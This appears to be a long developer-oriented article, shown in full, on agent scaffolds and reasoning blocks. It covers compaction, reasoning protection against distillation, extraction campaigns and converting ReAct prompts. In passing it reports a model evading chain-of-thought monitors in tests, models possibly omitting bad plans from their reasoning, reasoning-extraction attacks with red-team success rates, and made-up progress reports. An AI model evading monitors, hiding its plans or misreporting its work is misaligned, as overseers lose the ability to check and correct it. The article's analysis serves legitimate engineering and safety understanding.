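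Tool lists can change without the developer doing anything. Many agents get tools from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models. If a server reached through Anthropic's MCP connector changes its list between requests, and the developer hasn't pinned the list, Fable 5.2's reasoning blocks fail. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says the same change does not affect blocks from Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, so a test on one of those older models would miss the problem. Anthropic therefore tells developers who use the connector this way to test on Fable 5.2 as well.

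Some scaffolds damage reasoning blocks by accident. A library may convert each reply into its own format and discard anything that looks empty, including blocks with a blank text field. The safest approach is to store each reply exactly as it arrived and send that back.

Agents were already failing this way before the prefix check. In June 2026, a developer at the Japanese technology company Classmethod (2026) investigated why an agent on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, silently stopped responding from the tenth turn. The scaffold had removed tool calls from the history, which left reasoning blocks next to each other. The API rejected these adjacent blocks, which led to further failures. The stricter check makes such failures more likely, though its error messages are more specific about the cause.

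### Why compaction is the hardest case

Every long-running agent eventually fills its context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. Compaction makes room by replacing older turns with a summary. Many scaffolds keep the last few turns word for word because the agent is still working with those details.

This popular design conflicts with the prefix check. Suppose a scaffold summarises the first 40 steps of a run and keeps steps 41 to 45 in full. The model produced the reasoning in steps 41 to 45 with the original 40 steps in front of it. The summary has replaced those steps, so all five reasoning blocks fail the check, and these are probably the blocks the agent needs most.

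The simplest fix is for the scaffold to put the summary and the next instruction into a single message and start again from there, without returning any old reasoning. Anthropic recommends this method and says that it trains Claude on long tasks this way. It also says that the method performs about as well as more elaborate ones for most workloads, but gives no figures, so a developer whose agent depends on exact recent details should compare it with a more elaborate method. A scaffold can also keep the text and tool calls from recent turns and remove only the reasoning.

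Some scaffolds summarize the history in the background while the agent keeps working. The agent's new reasoning blocks are based on the old history, so they fail when the scaffold replaces that history with the summary. The developer has to either drop those blocks or make the agent wait for the summary.

The alternative is to let Anthropic's server do the work. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes two versions, both in beta:

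- In compaction on demand, the scaffold asks for a summary when it wants one and puts the returned block at the front of the history. This version can keep recent turns together with their reasoning, subject to some conditions, and it can run in the background.
- In compaction at a token threshold, the API writes the summary automatically when the conversation reaches a set length. If the scaffold then reinserts recent turns, it has to do so without their reasoning.

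A scaffold can also have the server clear old material by rule instead of summarizing it. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, the scaffold continues to send the full history, and the server trims it just before the prompt reaches the model. By default, the rule for tool results takes effect above 100,000 input tokens, keeps the three most recent tool uses and replaces each older result with a placeholder. Reasoning blocks remain valid because the check applies to the history the scaffold sent, not the trimmed version.

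These services give the provider more control over what stays in an agent's context. Developers can write their own summary prompt for server-side compaction, but an agent that must keep both its recent turns and their reasoning now depends on one company's beta feature. Using the same scaffold with another provider's model would require different code.

Saved sessions in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, could fail on follow-up turns because Anthropic's servers can reject old reasoning blocks if their signatures are not preserved exactly. OpenClaw already removed such blocks for Claude models that it reached through GitHub Copilot, and a change titled *fix(agents): drop Anthropic thinking blocks on replay (#44843)* extended this to Anthropic's models more widely. The developers' code comment attributes the failures to the signatures and does not mention edits to earlier messages, so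 this was probably a simpler problem than a failed prefix check. The fix keeps sessions usable, but the model has to continue without its earlier reasoning.

OpenClaw also keeps recent turns word for word when it compacts a conversation, according to its changelog entry *Compaction/Safeguard*. Any reasoning blocks in those turns would normally fail the prefix check on Fable 5.2. If the client has already removed those blocks, the earlier repair should prevent this failure too.

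The ready-made ReAct agent in Inspect, a safety-testing framework published by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), may have the same weakness. One of Inspect's compaction options clears reasoning from older turns, then removes old tool results. By default, it keeps the reasoning from one turn and the results of three tool uses. Clearing the oldest reasoning is allowed, but removing an old tool result changes a message before the remaining reasoning. That reasoning would fail on Fable 5.2 unless Inspect handles this separately for Claude.

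### When the model or the account changes

An append-only scaffold can still lose reasoning if another model takes over. Each model can read only certain other models' reasoning blocks. As a rule, a newer or more capable model can read blocks from an older or less capable one, but not the reverse. On Anthropic's own API, Fable 5.2 can read blocks from Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The only other model that can read blocks from Fable 5.2 is Mythos 5.2.

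Suppose a router sends routine steps to Sonnet 5.5 and hard ones to Fable 5.2 to save money. Fable 5.2 receives the reasoning from Sonnet's steps, but Sonnet receives only Fable's visible text and tool calls. The API drops Fable's reasoning blocks without returning an error or charging for them, although the first step after a switch may be slower and more expensive. Anthropic still recommends that scaffolds send every block, so that Fable 5.2 can read its own earlier reasoning when the router switches back to it.

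A fallback after a refusal has the same effect, since Anthropic's server can pass a declined Fable 5.2 request only to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Anthropic states that Fable 5.2 has the same refusal categories as Fable 5.1, so it can also refuse a ReAct prompt that asks for a scratchpad. Server fallback does not help in that case, because the server never retries a reasoning-extraction refusal on another model.

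Because the client carries the reasoning, every server that receives a reasoning block must be able to verify it. For several hours on 23 January 2026, conversations that moved between Anthropic's API and the Amazon or Google platforms failed with invalid signatures, although each platform worked normally by itself (Anthropic, *Elevated errors*, 2026). Anthropic advised customers not to mix traffic between the platforms until it had a fix.

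On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a reasoning block also works only in the account that created it or in a linked one, such as another account in the same parent organisation. Anthropic gives two reasons for this rule. A block can contain private information that isn't visible in the transcript, so sharing or leaking the transcript could expose it. The rule also makes it harder for banned users to continue the same transcripts from a new account. The API drops blocks from unlinked accounts without rejecting the request. If a researcher publishes a trajectory from Fable 5.2, others can read the visible steps but can't resume the run with the model's reasoning intact.

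### What other providers expect

Editing the history evidently puts OpenAI's encrypted reasoning at risk too. For advice on preserving reasoning when the history changes, OpenAI directs developers to guidance titled "Keep the prefix unchanged". An append-only scaffold is therefore a sensible default with either company's models.

OpenAI also offers compaction on its servers, either automatically at a set length or through a separate request. The example code in OpenAI's *Compaction* sends the current history, receives a shorter one and passes it back unchanged, followed by the user's next message. The shorter history includes an encrypted compaction item that the developer can't read, so part of what the agent carries forward from its earlier work is hidden along with its reasoning.

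Google's Gemini models use a similar object, which Google calls a thought signature. A developer cannot tell from the name whether editing an earlier message will cause an error, remove the reasoning or have no effect. Developers can test this with any provider that seals its reasoning by running a short session with several tool calls, changing one early message and checking what happens on the next request.

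DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights, returns reasoning as readable text. When developers run such a model on their own hardware, no outside server can reject an edited history. The scaffold can change the timestamp, summarise the first 40 steps and keep the next five with their reasoning. The developer still has to check that the kept reasoning makes sense in the new context, because it may refer to a search result that the summary left out.

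## The providers' case for protecting reasoning

When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it hid the model's reasoning and showed users a model-written summary instead. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. This first public explanation did not mention distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

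OpenAI wanted to be able to read o1's reasoning for warning signs, for example that the model was manipulating a user. That works only if the model reasons freely. If OpenAI rewarded reasoning that sounded polite and followed its content rules, the model might learn to leave a bad plan out of its reasoning and carry it out anyway. OpenAI therefore decided not to train policy compliance or user preferences into the reasoning, but it also did not want users to see reasoning without that training.

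This is a good reason to leave the reasoning untrained, but a weaker one for withholding it from a developer who is debugging an agent and wouldn't mind rough text. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages, and trained o1 to repeat useful ideas from its reasoning in the answer to make up for some of them.

OpenAI still makes the monitoring argument. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring a model's reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model could evade such monitors in tests, mostly when testers had told it to try, and called the ability to monitor reasoning a core research goal.

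### The argument from distillation

OpenAI and Anthropic now cite distillation as the main reason for their newest restrictions. In distillation, a student model learns from training data that a teacher model supplies. AI companies distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "adversarial distillation" for copying that is often covert and often breaks the teacher's terms of use. It counts the collection of reasoning among the most urgent forms.

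Reasoning is good training material because it contains steps that the answer leaves out. When a model fixes a bug, the answer contains the corrected code, but the reasoning may also include the causes the model rejected and where it noticed that its first fix would break something else. A student model trained on the reasoning can imitate this search, which it would have to work out for itself if it were trained only on answers.

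Refusing dangerous requests does not prevent this, because the requests can be harmless. OpenAI argues that a student trained on many ordinary coding and defensive security tasks may learn skills that also work for attacks. The student won't necessarily learn to refuse anything. Some of the teacher's protection comes from classifiers on the provider's servers and staff who ban abusive accounts, and is not in the outputs the student learns from. The Forum warns that distilled models can keep strong coding abilities but little or none of the teacher's safety training. Whoever owns the copy can also run it on hardware where the original developer can't monitor it or switch it off.

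According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, independent testers at UK AISI spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra, without the cyber safeguards of the public version, succeeded in all 12 attempts. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time. These results are for a teacher model, so they don't show how much of the skill a student model could learn, but they make it plausible that even a mediocre copy without safeguards would be dangerous.

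Some support comes from outside the industry. CNAS (2026), a national-security think tank in Washington, calls adversarial distillation a strategic vulnerability for the United States. It points out that a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on DeepSeek. The concern here is who gains the ability, so it would remain even if every copied model kept the original's safeguards. The example doesn't show that the system got its abilities from distillation.

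### OpenAI's teacher-student study

In November 2026 OpenAI reported an internal experiment on what reasoning traces add to training data. The researchers trained copies of the same pretrained student model on a teacher model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One training set contained what users normally see: final responses, reasoning summaries and the teacher's interactions with tools. The other included the teacher's exact reasoning traces.

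Training had two stages. First, in supervised fine-tuning, a student learns to reproduce the teacher's examples. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks itself and earns a reward for doing well. O'Shei calls the second stage "lightweight". OpenAI compared the students' cyber abilities after each stage.

After fine-tuning, the student trained on the exact traces usually did better than the one trained on the visible material. After reinforcement learning, according to OKDIARIO, it did better only at the largest inference budget OpenAI tested. The inference budget is the computation a model may use on a task, for instance by reasoning for longer. At smaller budgets, the student trained on the visible material did better.

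Other accounts describe this result less precisely. Asianet Newsable reports an advantage that persisted at "higher inference budgets", and O'Shei does not mention the budget. Neither OKDIARIO nor Asianet Newsable names the cybersecurity benchmarks or gives scores, so it is hard to tell whether the advantage was large.

None of the three explains why the order reversed. Perhaps a student that imitates full traces learns to reason at length, which helps if it has room to finish and hurts otherwise. A student that learned from summaries may reach an answer sooner.

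OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning may limit the transfer of cyber capabilities. That seems fair for attackers who can spend heavily on each task. Many probably can, if a median run against UK AISI's network cost only $168. For attackers with less computing power, the result is evidence against OpenAI's conclusion, because the visible outputs were the better training data.

The reported comparison is between two student models that both learned from the teacher, so it doesn't show how much either one gained. If most of the improvement came from the visible material, hiding the reasoning protects only the rest. Longer reinforcement learning might also erase or widen the difference between the students. The safety argument also depends on whether a student would comply with a request to help with an attack, but the reported results cover only skill.

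### The extraction campaigns

There is better evidence that people are trying to collect reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an effort, starting in the first week of July, to extract protected reasoning. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that the volume was low until 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI counted 16,000 requests with an extraction pattern from more than 4,000 users. That is about four requests per user, so most of the accounts probably did little to stand out individually. OpenAI found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users and said it had fully disrupted the cluster by 28 July.

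These figures count attempts. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI did not give a success rate, identify the models the operators targeted or say how many of the users had links to Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot, which leaves open whether the company directed them. OpenAI could not tell whether all the operators belonged to a single actor.

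Anthropic made a more direct accusation in September. According to Tom's Hardware, the company reported that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and had also recovered full reasoning traces from Claude. Moonshot had denied in July, before either company published its report, that it created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

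Companies other than Moonshot have faced such claims. OpenAI told the US Congress in February 2026 about activity suggesting that DeepSeek was trying to distil advanced American models, and Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation in June.

Researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, MATS Research and the security company Snyk have looked for traces of distillation in finished models. According to The Indian Express, they put 90 questions to several open-weight models. When they supplied the first few words of reasoning from a proprietary model, Kimi K3 in particular continued in a similar way. For certain prompts, its output was strikingly close to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, showed no such resemblance to the Claude model, which suggests that not all open-weight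 models share the similarity. The researchers still wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation".

OpenAI also reports that it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week for unauthorised distillation, and that the pace rose markedly over the summer of 2026. The rise could reflect more attacks, better detection or both. OKDIARIO adds that many of these distillation campaigns try to extract reasoning.

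Schneier (2026), in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*, reports that outside researchers recovered protected reasoning from all three large providers' models and found 182 credentials in logs that developers had shared publicly. The providers say they have since fixed the weakness. The finding supports Anthropic's privacy reason for tying each reasoning block to one account, but not hiding the reasoning from the account's owner. The developers who shared those logs did not know what the encrypted blocks contained, and they might have noticed a password if they had been able to read the text.

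### What the new safeguards achieved

OpenAI tested its defences with automated red-teaming, in which AI models attack a target model and adapt to its responses. ITHome reports that the results combine attacks from six models that had no access to the target's internals. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded.

| What the attacker tries to recover | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
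|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The first column supports the providers' case as much as the second does. More than half of the attacks on an earlier request succeeded against OpenAI's flagship model at the time, so the company had good reason to tighten its protections.

It is harder to tell which protection made the difference, because OpenAI changed the model and several safeguards at once, and the pooled figures don't separate their effects. Besides the refusal training and the classifiers, OpenAI stopped older models from reading the new models' reasoning. It also now discards reasoning when someone alters an earlier message, much as Anthropic's prefix check can. OKDIARIO reports that the output classifiers inspect the data a model passes to its tools, which supports O'Shei's account of that point.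 Some of these measures burden honest developers far more than others do. If blocking older models had stopped most of the attacks on earlier requests, OpenAI could perhaps relax its rules on edited histories without losing much protection.

Even a low success rate can yield many traces when attackers send enough requests. If 0.9% of the 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July had succeeded, the operators would have collected 144 traces; at 22.9%, they would have collected more than 3,600. These figures are only illustrative, because OpenAI's test attacks may have been better or worse than the real ones, but they show why the company bans accounts as well as hardening its models. The evaluation did not measure how many traces someone needs to train a useful student model, and its results from six automated attackers cannot establish what a patient human team would find.

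### Motives, evidence and visible outputs

Providers have a commercial reason to protect reasoning. In 2024, OpenAI named competitive advantage as one reason for hiding it, and its 2026 post, though mostly about safety, also mentions intellectual property concerns. O'Shei objects that companies treat reasoning as proprietary even though users pay for it and need it to trace what an agent did. It is hard to infer a company's motive from its policy, because concern about either competitors or misuse alone would be enough reason to hide reasoning.

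The details of Anthropic's policy give a little evidence about its motives. Its prefix check covers every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only newer accounts on models such as Haiku 5.5. A company worried about dangerous abilities would likely apply stricter rules to more capable models, but the most capable models are also the most valuable to copy. A company concerned only with cyberattacks would also have less reason to cover Haiku 5.5, the smallest model in the range.

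The safety argument can be right even though the providers' motives are mixed, and the critics have interests of their own. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, which competes with both OpenAI and Anthropic, has defended distillation as an important principle of the open-source ecosystem and warned that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage. Since both sides have a stake, it is better to ask how much of their evidence anyone else has checked.

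Outsiders have checked little of this evidence. OpenAI ran the student study and the attack tests, and the campaign figures come from the companies' own investigations. Outsiders have confirmed that extraction was possible and that one of the teacher models has dangerous skills. OpenAI still only predicts the harm itself, saying that an adversary "might" distil those skills into another model and use it for an attack.

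The companies can fairly reply that they cannot publish users' logs or explain how they detect attackers without creating new risks, and that waiting for a proven case could take too long, because nobody can recall a copied model. But the student study involves neither logs nor detection methods, so a body such as UK AISI could repeat it with a range of students and budgets. That would do more for the providers' case than another set of enforcement figures.

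Another objection is that attackers can still copy a great deal when the reasoning is hidden. The Frontier Model Forum itself describes attackers who build training sets from ordinary prompts and responses. In *When Internalization Fails*, researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on mathematics solutions by two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Of the shorter substitutes they tested for the full reasoning, the text that the larger models wrote after they finished reasoning gave the best balance of accuracy and length. It also did better than generic summaries of the same length. On a commercial model, that text is the part users can see. The result may not carry over from mathematics to cybersecurity, but it fits OpenAI's finding that training on visible material worked better at smaller budgets.

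*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in which the outputs that make a model more useful can also make it easier to imitate. It presents this as a game where the teacher has to stay useful to its customers while the student adapts to whatever the teacher releases. For example, OpenAI tried to make up for hiding o1's reasoning by training the model to put useful ideas from that reasoning into its answers. This helps users, but it probably also helps anyone who trains on the answers.

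Providers can answer that a defence may be worth having even if it stops only some of the copying. They have to sell answers, but they can withhold raw reasoning and still have a product. If exact traces help a student model most when it can use a lot of computation, withholding them may also protect the abilities that matter most in a long and difficult attack. This is probably the best argument for the policy, though it depends heavily on one internal study. It also leaves out what developers and outside overseers lose when they can't read the reasoning.

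Some ordinary ReAct agents will inevitably look suspicious under this defence. A trajectory with a written thought before every action combines explanations, tool calls and results, and the Forum lists agentic coding and tool use among the abilities that attackers want to copy. The Forum also concedes that each way of collecting reasoning has benign uses. A developer who logs an agent's thoughts to diagnose a failure sends much the same requests as someone building a training set. The two differ in how many requests they send and how they use the log, and a classifier that reads one request cannot detect either difference. OpenAI's investigations of account networks can at least detect the scale, so they are probably a fairer way to tell the two apart than refusing the prompt.

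## The case for leaving the thought implicit

Developers have to build agents that work under the providers' policy, whatever its merits, and the simplest way is to stop asking for the written thought. The model still takes an action, reads the result and decides what to do next, but it decides in its native reasoning. This design is called an implicit-thought scaffold, and it requires only tool calls and perhaps a short explanation from the model.

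### A common design without a settled name

Developers already build agents like this under different names. Respan, a software vendor, calls the design "native tool calling" and describes it as the same loop with the thought hidden inside the model's reasoning. FutureAGI, another vendor, still calls it ReAct and writes that modern versions often show only the action and the observation. Neither company gives figures for how common the design is.

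Khan calls the thought "implicit" in LangGraph's ready-made ReAct agent, which makes one model call per step. He means this as a criticism, after his Llama run produced no thoughts. A commenter in the Hugging Face forum thread *Making a model "think" before doing a tool call (ReAct paper)* makes the same complaint about LangGraph and another library, smolagents, arguing that their loops go from action to action and are not faithful to the original ReAct paper.

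Both critics are right about models without native reasoning, which don't reason in words at all if they skip the written thought. The same code behaves differently with a reasoning model, and Khan himself notes that the one-call design works better with these models. Whether the thought is implicit or missing therefore depends on the model and its settings as well as the scaffold.

*Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (2025), a paper on search agents, uses two prompts. Models "with internal thinking", such as Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1, are told to output only the next action. Other models are told to write a thinking process first and then the action. The action-only prompt describes the history as earlier queries and their results, with no mention of earlier reasoning. A scaffold for Claude would normally send that reasoning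 back too, so the two designs can behave differently even though neither contains a written thought.

### Why one layer of reasoning may be enough

The main argument is that a model with interleaved thinking already reasons about each result before its next tool call, so asking for a separate written thought is redundant. Anthropic suggests telling Fable 5 to act once it has enough information and to leave options it won't pursue out of user-facing messages. The suggested wording exempts thinking blocks. Anthropic also warns that instructions written for older models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its output worse.

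Khan credits written thoughts with better search queries, more coherence between steps and easier debugging. Native reasoning can plausibly provide the first two, as long as the scaffold sends it back to the model, but it does little for debugging if the developer can't read it.

Forcing a model to write a thought doesn't guarantee a useful one either. In Khan's recorded run, an agent asked to find out who heads OpenAI began all three of its thoughts with the same sentence. Its first search failed with an error about date settings, but the printed part of the next thought did not mention the error, and the agent repeated the query. Khan also tried a Qwen3 reasoning model on the price of gold. He presents its written thought as deeper than Llama's, but it opens with a remark about the prompt's formatting instructions. These are single runs, and a better prompt might have produced better thoughts.

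Leaving the thought implicit saves less money than it might seem. Suppose an agent on Fable 5.1 writes a 50-token thought at each of 100 steps. At $50 per million output tokens, writing them costs 25 cents. The scaffold also resends every thought on all later requests, which adds almost 250,000 input tokens. Those tokens cost about $2.50 at the full input price but only about 6 cents at the cached rate, plus the cost of storing the text in the cache. Removing the thoughts saves this money, but the developer still pays for native reasoning, which will often be much longer than the thoughts removed.

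The most practical reason to leave the thought implicit is compliance, because the scaffold no longer contains the request that Anthropic's classifier screens for. Removing the request doesn't make the agent better at its task, and it brings no benefit on a model that accepts written thoughts.

### Converting a classic prompt

The classic format is still in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents a prompt with alternating "Thought" and "Action" lines as typical. *DeReAct* (2026), a paper on making agents more reliable, uses a prompt that requires exactly one of each in every response, for both general assistant tasks and software repairs. A developer can convert such a prompt in five steps.

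1. Remove the thought everywhere. The system prompt is the obvious place, but worked examples can also contain thoughts, and a tool may have a "thought" argument. Anthropic advises developers to audit their skills as well. In the *DeReAct* prompt, the final step also asks for a thought explaining why the task is complete, which a developer could easily miss.
2. Check that native reasoning is on. According to Anthropic, Claude 5 and later models reason by default, while Opus 4.8 does not reason until the developer sets thinking to "adaptive". Anyone who deletes the written thoughts on Opus 4.8 and forgets this setting will have an agent with neither kind of reasoning.
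3. Declare each action as a tool, and delete the stop sequence and the text parser.
4. Send every reasoning block back unchanged.
5. Check for a refusal before looking for a tool call.

The second step may also require a higher output limit. Native reasoning counts towards the maximum reply length, so a limit chosen for one short thought and one action could cut the model off before it acts.

The fourth step matters more than in the classic design. *Think or Remember* (2026) treats written thoughts and native reasoning as separate channels and compares agents that keep native reasoning in the history with agents that drop it. In one set of runs, 149 of the 185 requests without native reasoning still contained written thoughts from earlier steps. An implicit-thought agent has no written thoughts to fall back on, so if the scaffold loses its reasoning blocks, the model has to continue from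 the actions, results and any short explanations.

For the Milhouse agent, the old instructions might look like this:

```text
Answer the question using search, lookup and finish.
At every step, write:
Thought: your reasoning about what to do next
Action: tool_name(argument)
```

The new instructions are shorter because the API now handles the format:

```text
Answer the question using the search and lookup tools.
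When you have the answer, give it in one sentence and
name the passage that supports it.
```

The task still takes the same three steps. In this table the thoughts are paraphrased and the new run is an illustration.

| Step | Before: text that the model writes | After: what the scaffold receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thought: the song does not matter; find Milhouse. Action: `search(Milhouse)` | An encrypted reasoning block and a call to `search` with "Milhouse" |
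| 2 | Thought: nothing about the name yet; look for that phrase. Action: `lookup(named after)` | An encrypted reasoning block and a call to `lookup` with "named after" |
| 3 | Thought: that settles it. Action: `finish(Richard Nixon)` | Perhaps another reasoning block, then "Richard Nixon. The page traces the name to his middle name, Milhous." |

The third row includes "perhaps" because adaptive thinking lets the model skip reasoning when a step looks easy. The first two steps could lack a block for the same reason. Developers can raise the effort setting to make the model reason more often, but the setting is only soft guidance, so it can't guarantee a thought before every action.

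The whole loop fits in a few lines:

```text
history = [question]

repeat up to max_steps:
    reply = model(instructions, tools, history, thinking="adaptive")

    if reply.stop_reason == "refusal":
        log(reply.stop_details)
        stop and report the refusal      # discard any partial output

    if reply reached a length limit:
        stop and report it               # this is not a final answer

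    add reply.content to history         # every block, unchanged

    if reply contains no tool call:
        return reply.text

    run the tool calls
    add their results to history

report that the agent ran out of steps
```

The refusal check comes first so that the loop can't return an empty refusal as the answer.

Treating a reply without a tool call as the answer can also end a task too early. Anthropic reports that, deep into a long session, Fable 5 occasionally ends its turn by saying it will now do something, without making the call. This loop would return that statement to the user as the finished result. Anthropic suggests instructing the model to check its last paragraph before stopping and, if it has only promised to do something, to do it. For long tasks, developers could also keep `finish` as a tool so that the scaffold can tell a completed job from an unfinished one.

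### When the agent has to use a tool

Some scaffolds force tool calls, for example to make an agent search before it answers. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 reject forced calls with a 400 error. This restriction matters less for an implicit-thought scaffold, because forcing the action would remove the thought that the design relies on. On Claude models that still accept forced calls, such as Fable 5, the reply starts with the tool call and contains no reasoning block.

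As an alternative to forcing a tool call, Anthropic recommends leaving the tool choice on automatic, naming the tool in the instructions and setting `strict` to true. The strict setting makes any call match the tool's declared format, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will make one. If the application needs a call on a particular turn, the scaffold can add a system message after the user's latest message, saying that the call is required and that the reply should begin with it. That message has to stay in the history.

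An instruction to call a tool is a weaker guarantee than a forced call. If skipping the search could cause harm, the scaffold should check that the search happened and withhold the answer if it didn't. A developer who forced a tool call only to get data in a fixed format can more easily use Anthropic's JSON output setting, which doesn't need a tool.

### What a developer can still ask for

An agent can explain its work without writing out each thought. Anthropic still allows requests for a short explanation, the evidence for a result or a summary of the agent's actions, and developers can turn on the provider's reasoning summary, though none of these is the reasoning itself.

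| What the developer requests | Who writes it | How it differs from the reasoning | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short explanation | The model that does the task | It gives a reason for a reader and may leave out doubts and rejected options | Compare it with the actions, though the real reason may remain hidden |
| Evidence for a result | The model that does the task | It supports the answer without describing how the model reached it | Compare it with the tool results |
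| Summary of actions | The model that does the task, or the scaffold | It covers what the agent did and leaves out why | Compare it with the log of tool calls |
| Reasoning summary | A different model from the provider | It condenses the reasoning and leaves out detail | The developer has no original to compare it with |

Evidence is probably the most useful of these to someone who wants a correct answer. If the agent reports that Milhouse's name comes from Nixon and cites a passage, anyone can find that passage in the second tool result. For long runs, Anthropic recommends telling Fable 5 to check every claim in a progress report against a tool result. Anthropic says this nearly eliminated made-up reports in tests designed to provoke them, but gives no numbers.

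Anthropic allows requests to explain an answer, but warns that telling Fable 5 to repeat, transcribe or explain its internal reasoning may cause a refusal. "Which passage supports this answer?" is therefore safer than "Explain the reasoning that led you here", even though both might get the same sentence in reply. Asking for the explanation after the action is probably safer too, because one documented trigger for refusals is a section that the model fills in before answering.

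Even a permitted explanation can be hard to follow if the model writes it as though the reader had seen its reasoning. Anthropic lists references to thinking the reader never saw among the problems in Fable 5's messages after long tool sessions, and suggests telling the model that the final summary is for a reader who saw none of the work.

Developers shouldn't treat the progress updates that some Claude models write as a complete log, because the models may skip any of them and write fewer at higher effort and in long chains of tool calls. Anthropic also describes a `send_to_user` tool that delivers messages to the user word for word, but it tells developers not to use the tool for narration or reasoning, which would include the old "Thought" line.

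### Plans and notes as task documents

An agent on a long job may need a written record that outlasts its context window. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OPENDEV, an open-source coding agent. Its planning subagent can read the project but cannot change it, and writes a file covering the goal, context, files to modify or create, implementation steps, ways to verify the work, and risks. The user can approve the plan or send it back with comments.

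An agent's notes file is a work product, like a design document a programmer writes for a colleague. It contains conclusions about the task and need not record how the model reached them. Anthropic recommends that Fable 5 keep notes between sessions, with one lesson per file and a one-line summary at the top. The notes should include corrections, approaches that worked and why they mattered.

The boundary is less clear when the agent updates its notes at every step. Anthropic's triggers include private notes and a running log of the model's reasoning. "The login test fails because the token expires after an hour; fix the refresh call and test again" is a note about the software. "I first suspected the cache, then wondered about the token" is closer to a record of thinking. A plan that lists a rejected option and the reason for rejecting it falls in between, though engineers routinely include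 both in design documents.

The best way to tell a task document from a written thought is probably to ask who will use it. A document that would let a colleague take over the job is easy to defend as a task document. If the scaffold requires an entry before every tool call and nobody needs the entries for the work, the developer has probably recreated ReAct's written thought in a file. Anthropic has not published a precise boundary, so a developer with a borderline design still has to test it.

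Plan files also give developers back some of the control they lost over thoughts. A person can correct a mistaken step in the file and have the agent reread it. The correction reaches the model as a new tool result, so earlier messages don't change and the reasoning blocks stay valid. But if the scaffold keeps a copy of the plan in the system prompt, updating that copy invalidates the blocks.

### Designs that force a separate thinking step

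Other developers have done the opposite and made the written thought a required step. Bui argues that standard ReAct limits deliberation because tool descriptions take up context and create pressure to act quickly. When thinking is on, OPENDEV therefore makes a separate model call without tools before each action. This call produces a trace analysing the situation, possible approaches and risks. OPENDEV adds the trace to the conversation as a reminder, and the action model reads it before choosing a tool.

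Users can turn thinking off or set its depth to low, medium or high. At the high setting, a critique model reviews the trace and the thinking model revises it. Bui first applied this critique to every trace but found it too slow for routine work. Thinking, critique and action can each use a different model.

Khan's simpler repair for missing thoughts makes two requests per round, built as a graph with two nodes. The "think" node asks for exactly one short paragraph that begins with "Thought:", reflects on what the agent has learned, and states the next step. The "act" node asks for one tool call or a final answer. This guarantees a visible thought but roughly doubles the number of model calls per round.

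The classifier is likely to flag only some parts of these designs. Neither Bui nor Khan discusses Anthropic's triggers, so these ratings are inferences from the wording.

| Part of the design | What it asks for | Likely conflict |
|---|---|---|
| OPENDEV's thinking call | A reasoning trace before the action | High |
| OPENDEV's critique and revision | A review of the trace, then a new version of it | Low for the review, high for the revision |
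| OPENDEV's plan file | A document for the user to approve | Low |
| Khan's "think" node | A paragraph of reflection and a next step | High |
| Khan's "act" node | One tool call or an answer | Low |

OPENDEV may need only a change of settings to become an implicit-thought scaffold. With thinking off, its loop goes straight to the action call, which can be assigned to a reasoning model. A team that wants to keep the separate trace could instead assign the thinking role to an open-weight model. The trace would be readable, but it would only be input to the action model and would not show how that model used it.

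Khan's graph has a second problem on models with a prefix check. It adds the "think" and "act" instructions to individual requests but leaves them out of the saved history. It also offers tools in one request and none in the next. Both change what came before a reasoning block, so blocks from earlier steps would fail the check on Fable 5.2. The simplest conversion is to remove the "think" node, save any remaining instruction in the history and keep the tool list constant. If users want to see what the agent is doing, the "act" instruction could ask for a sentence on what it found and will do next.

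### What the scaffold gives up

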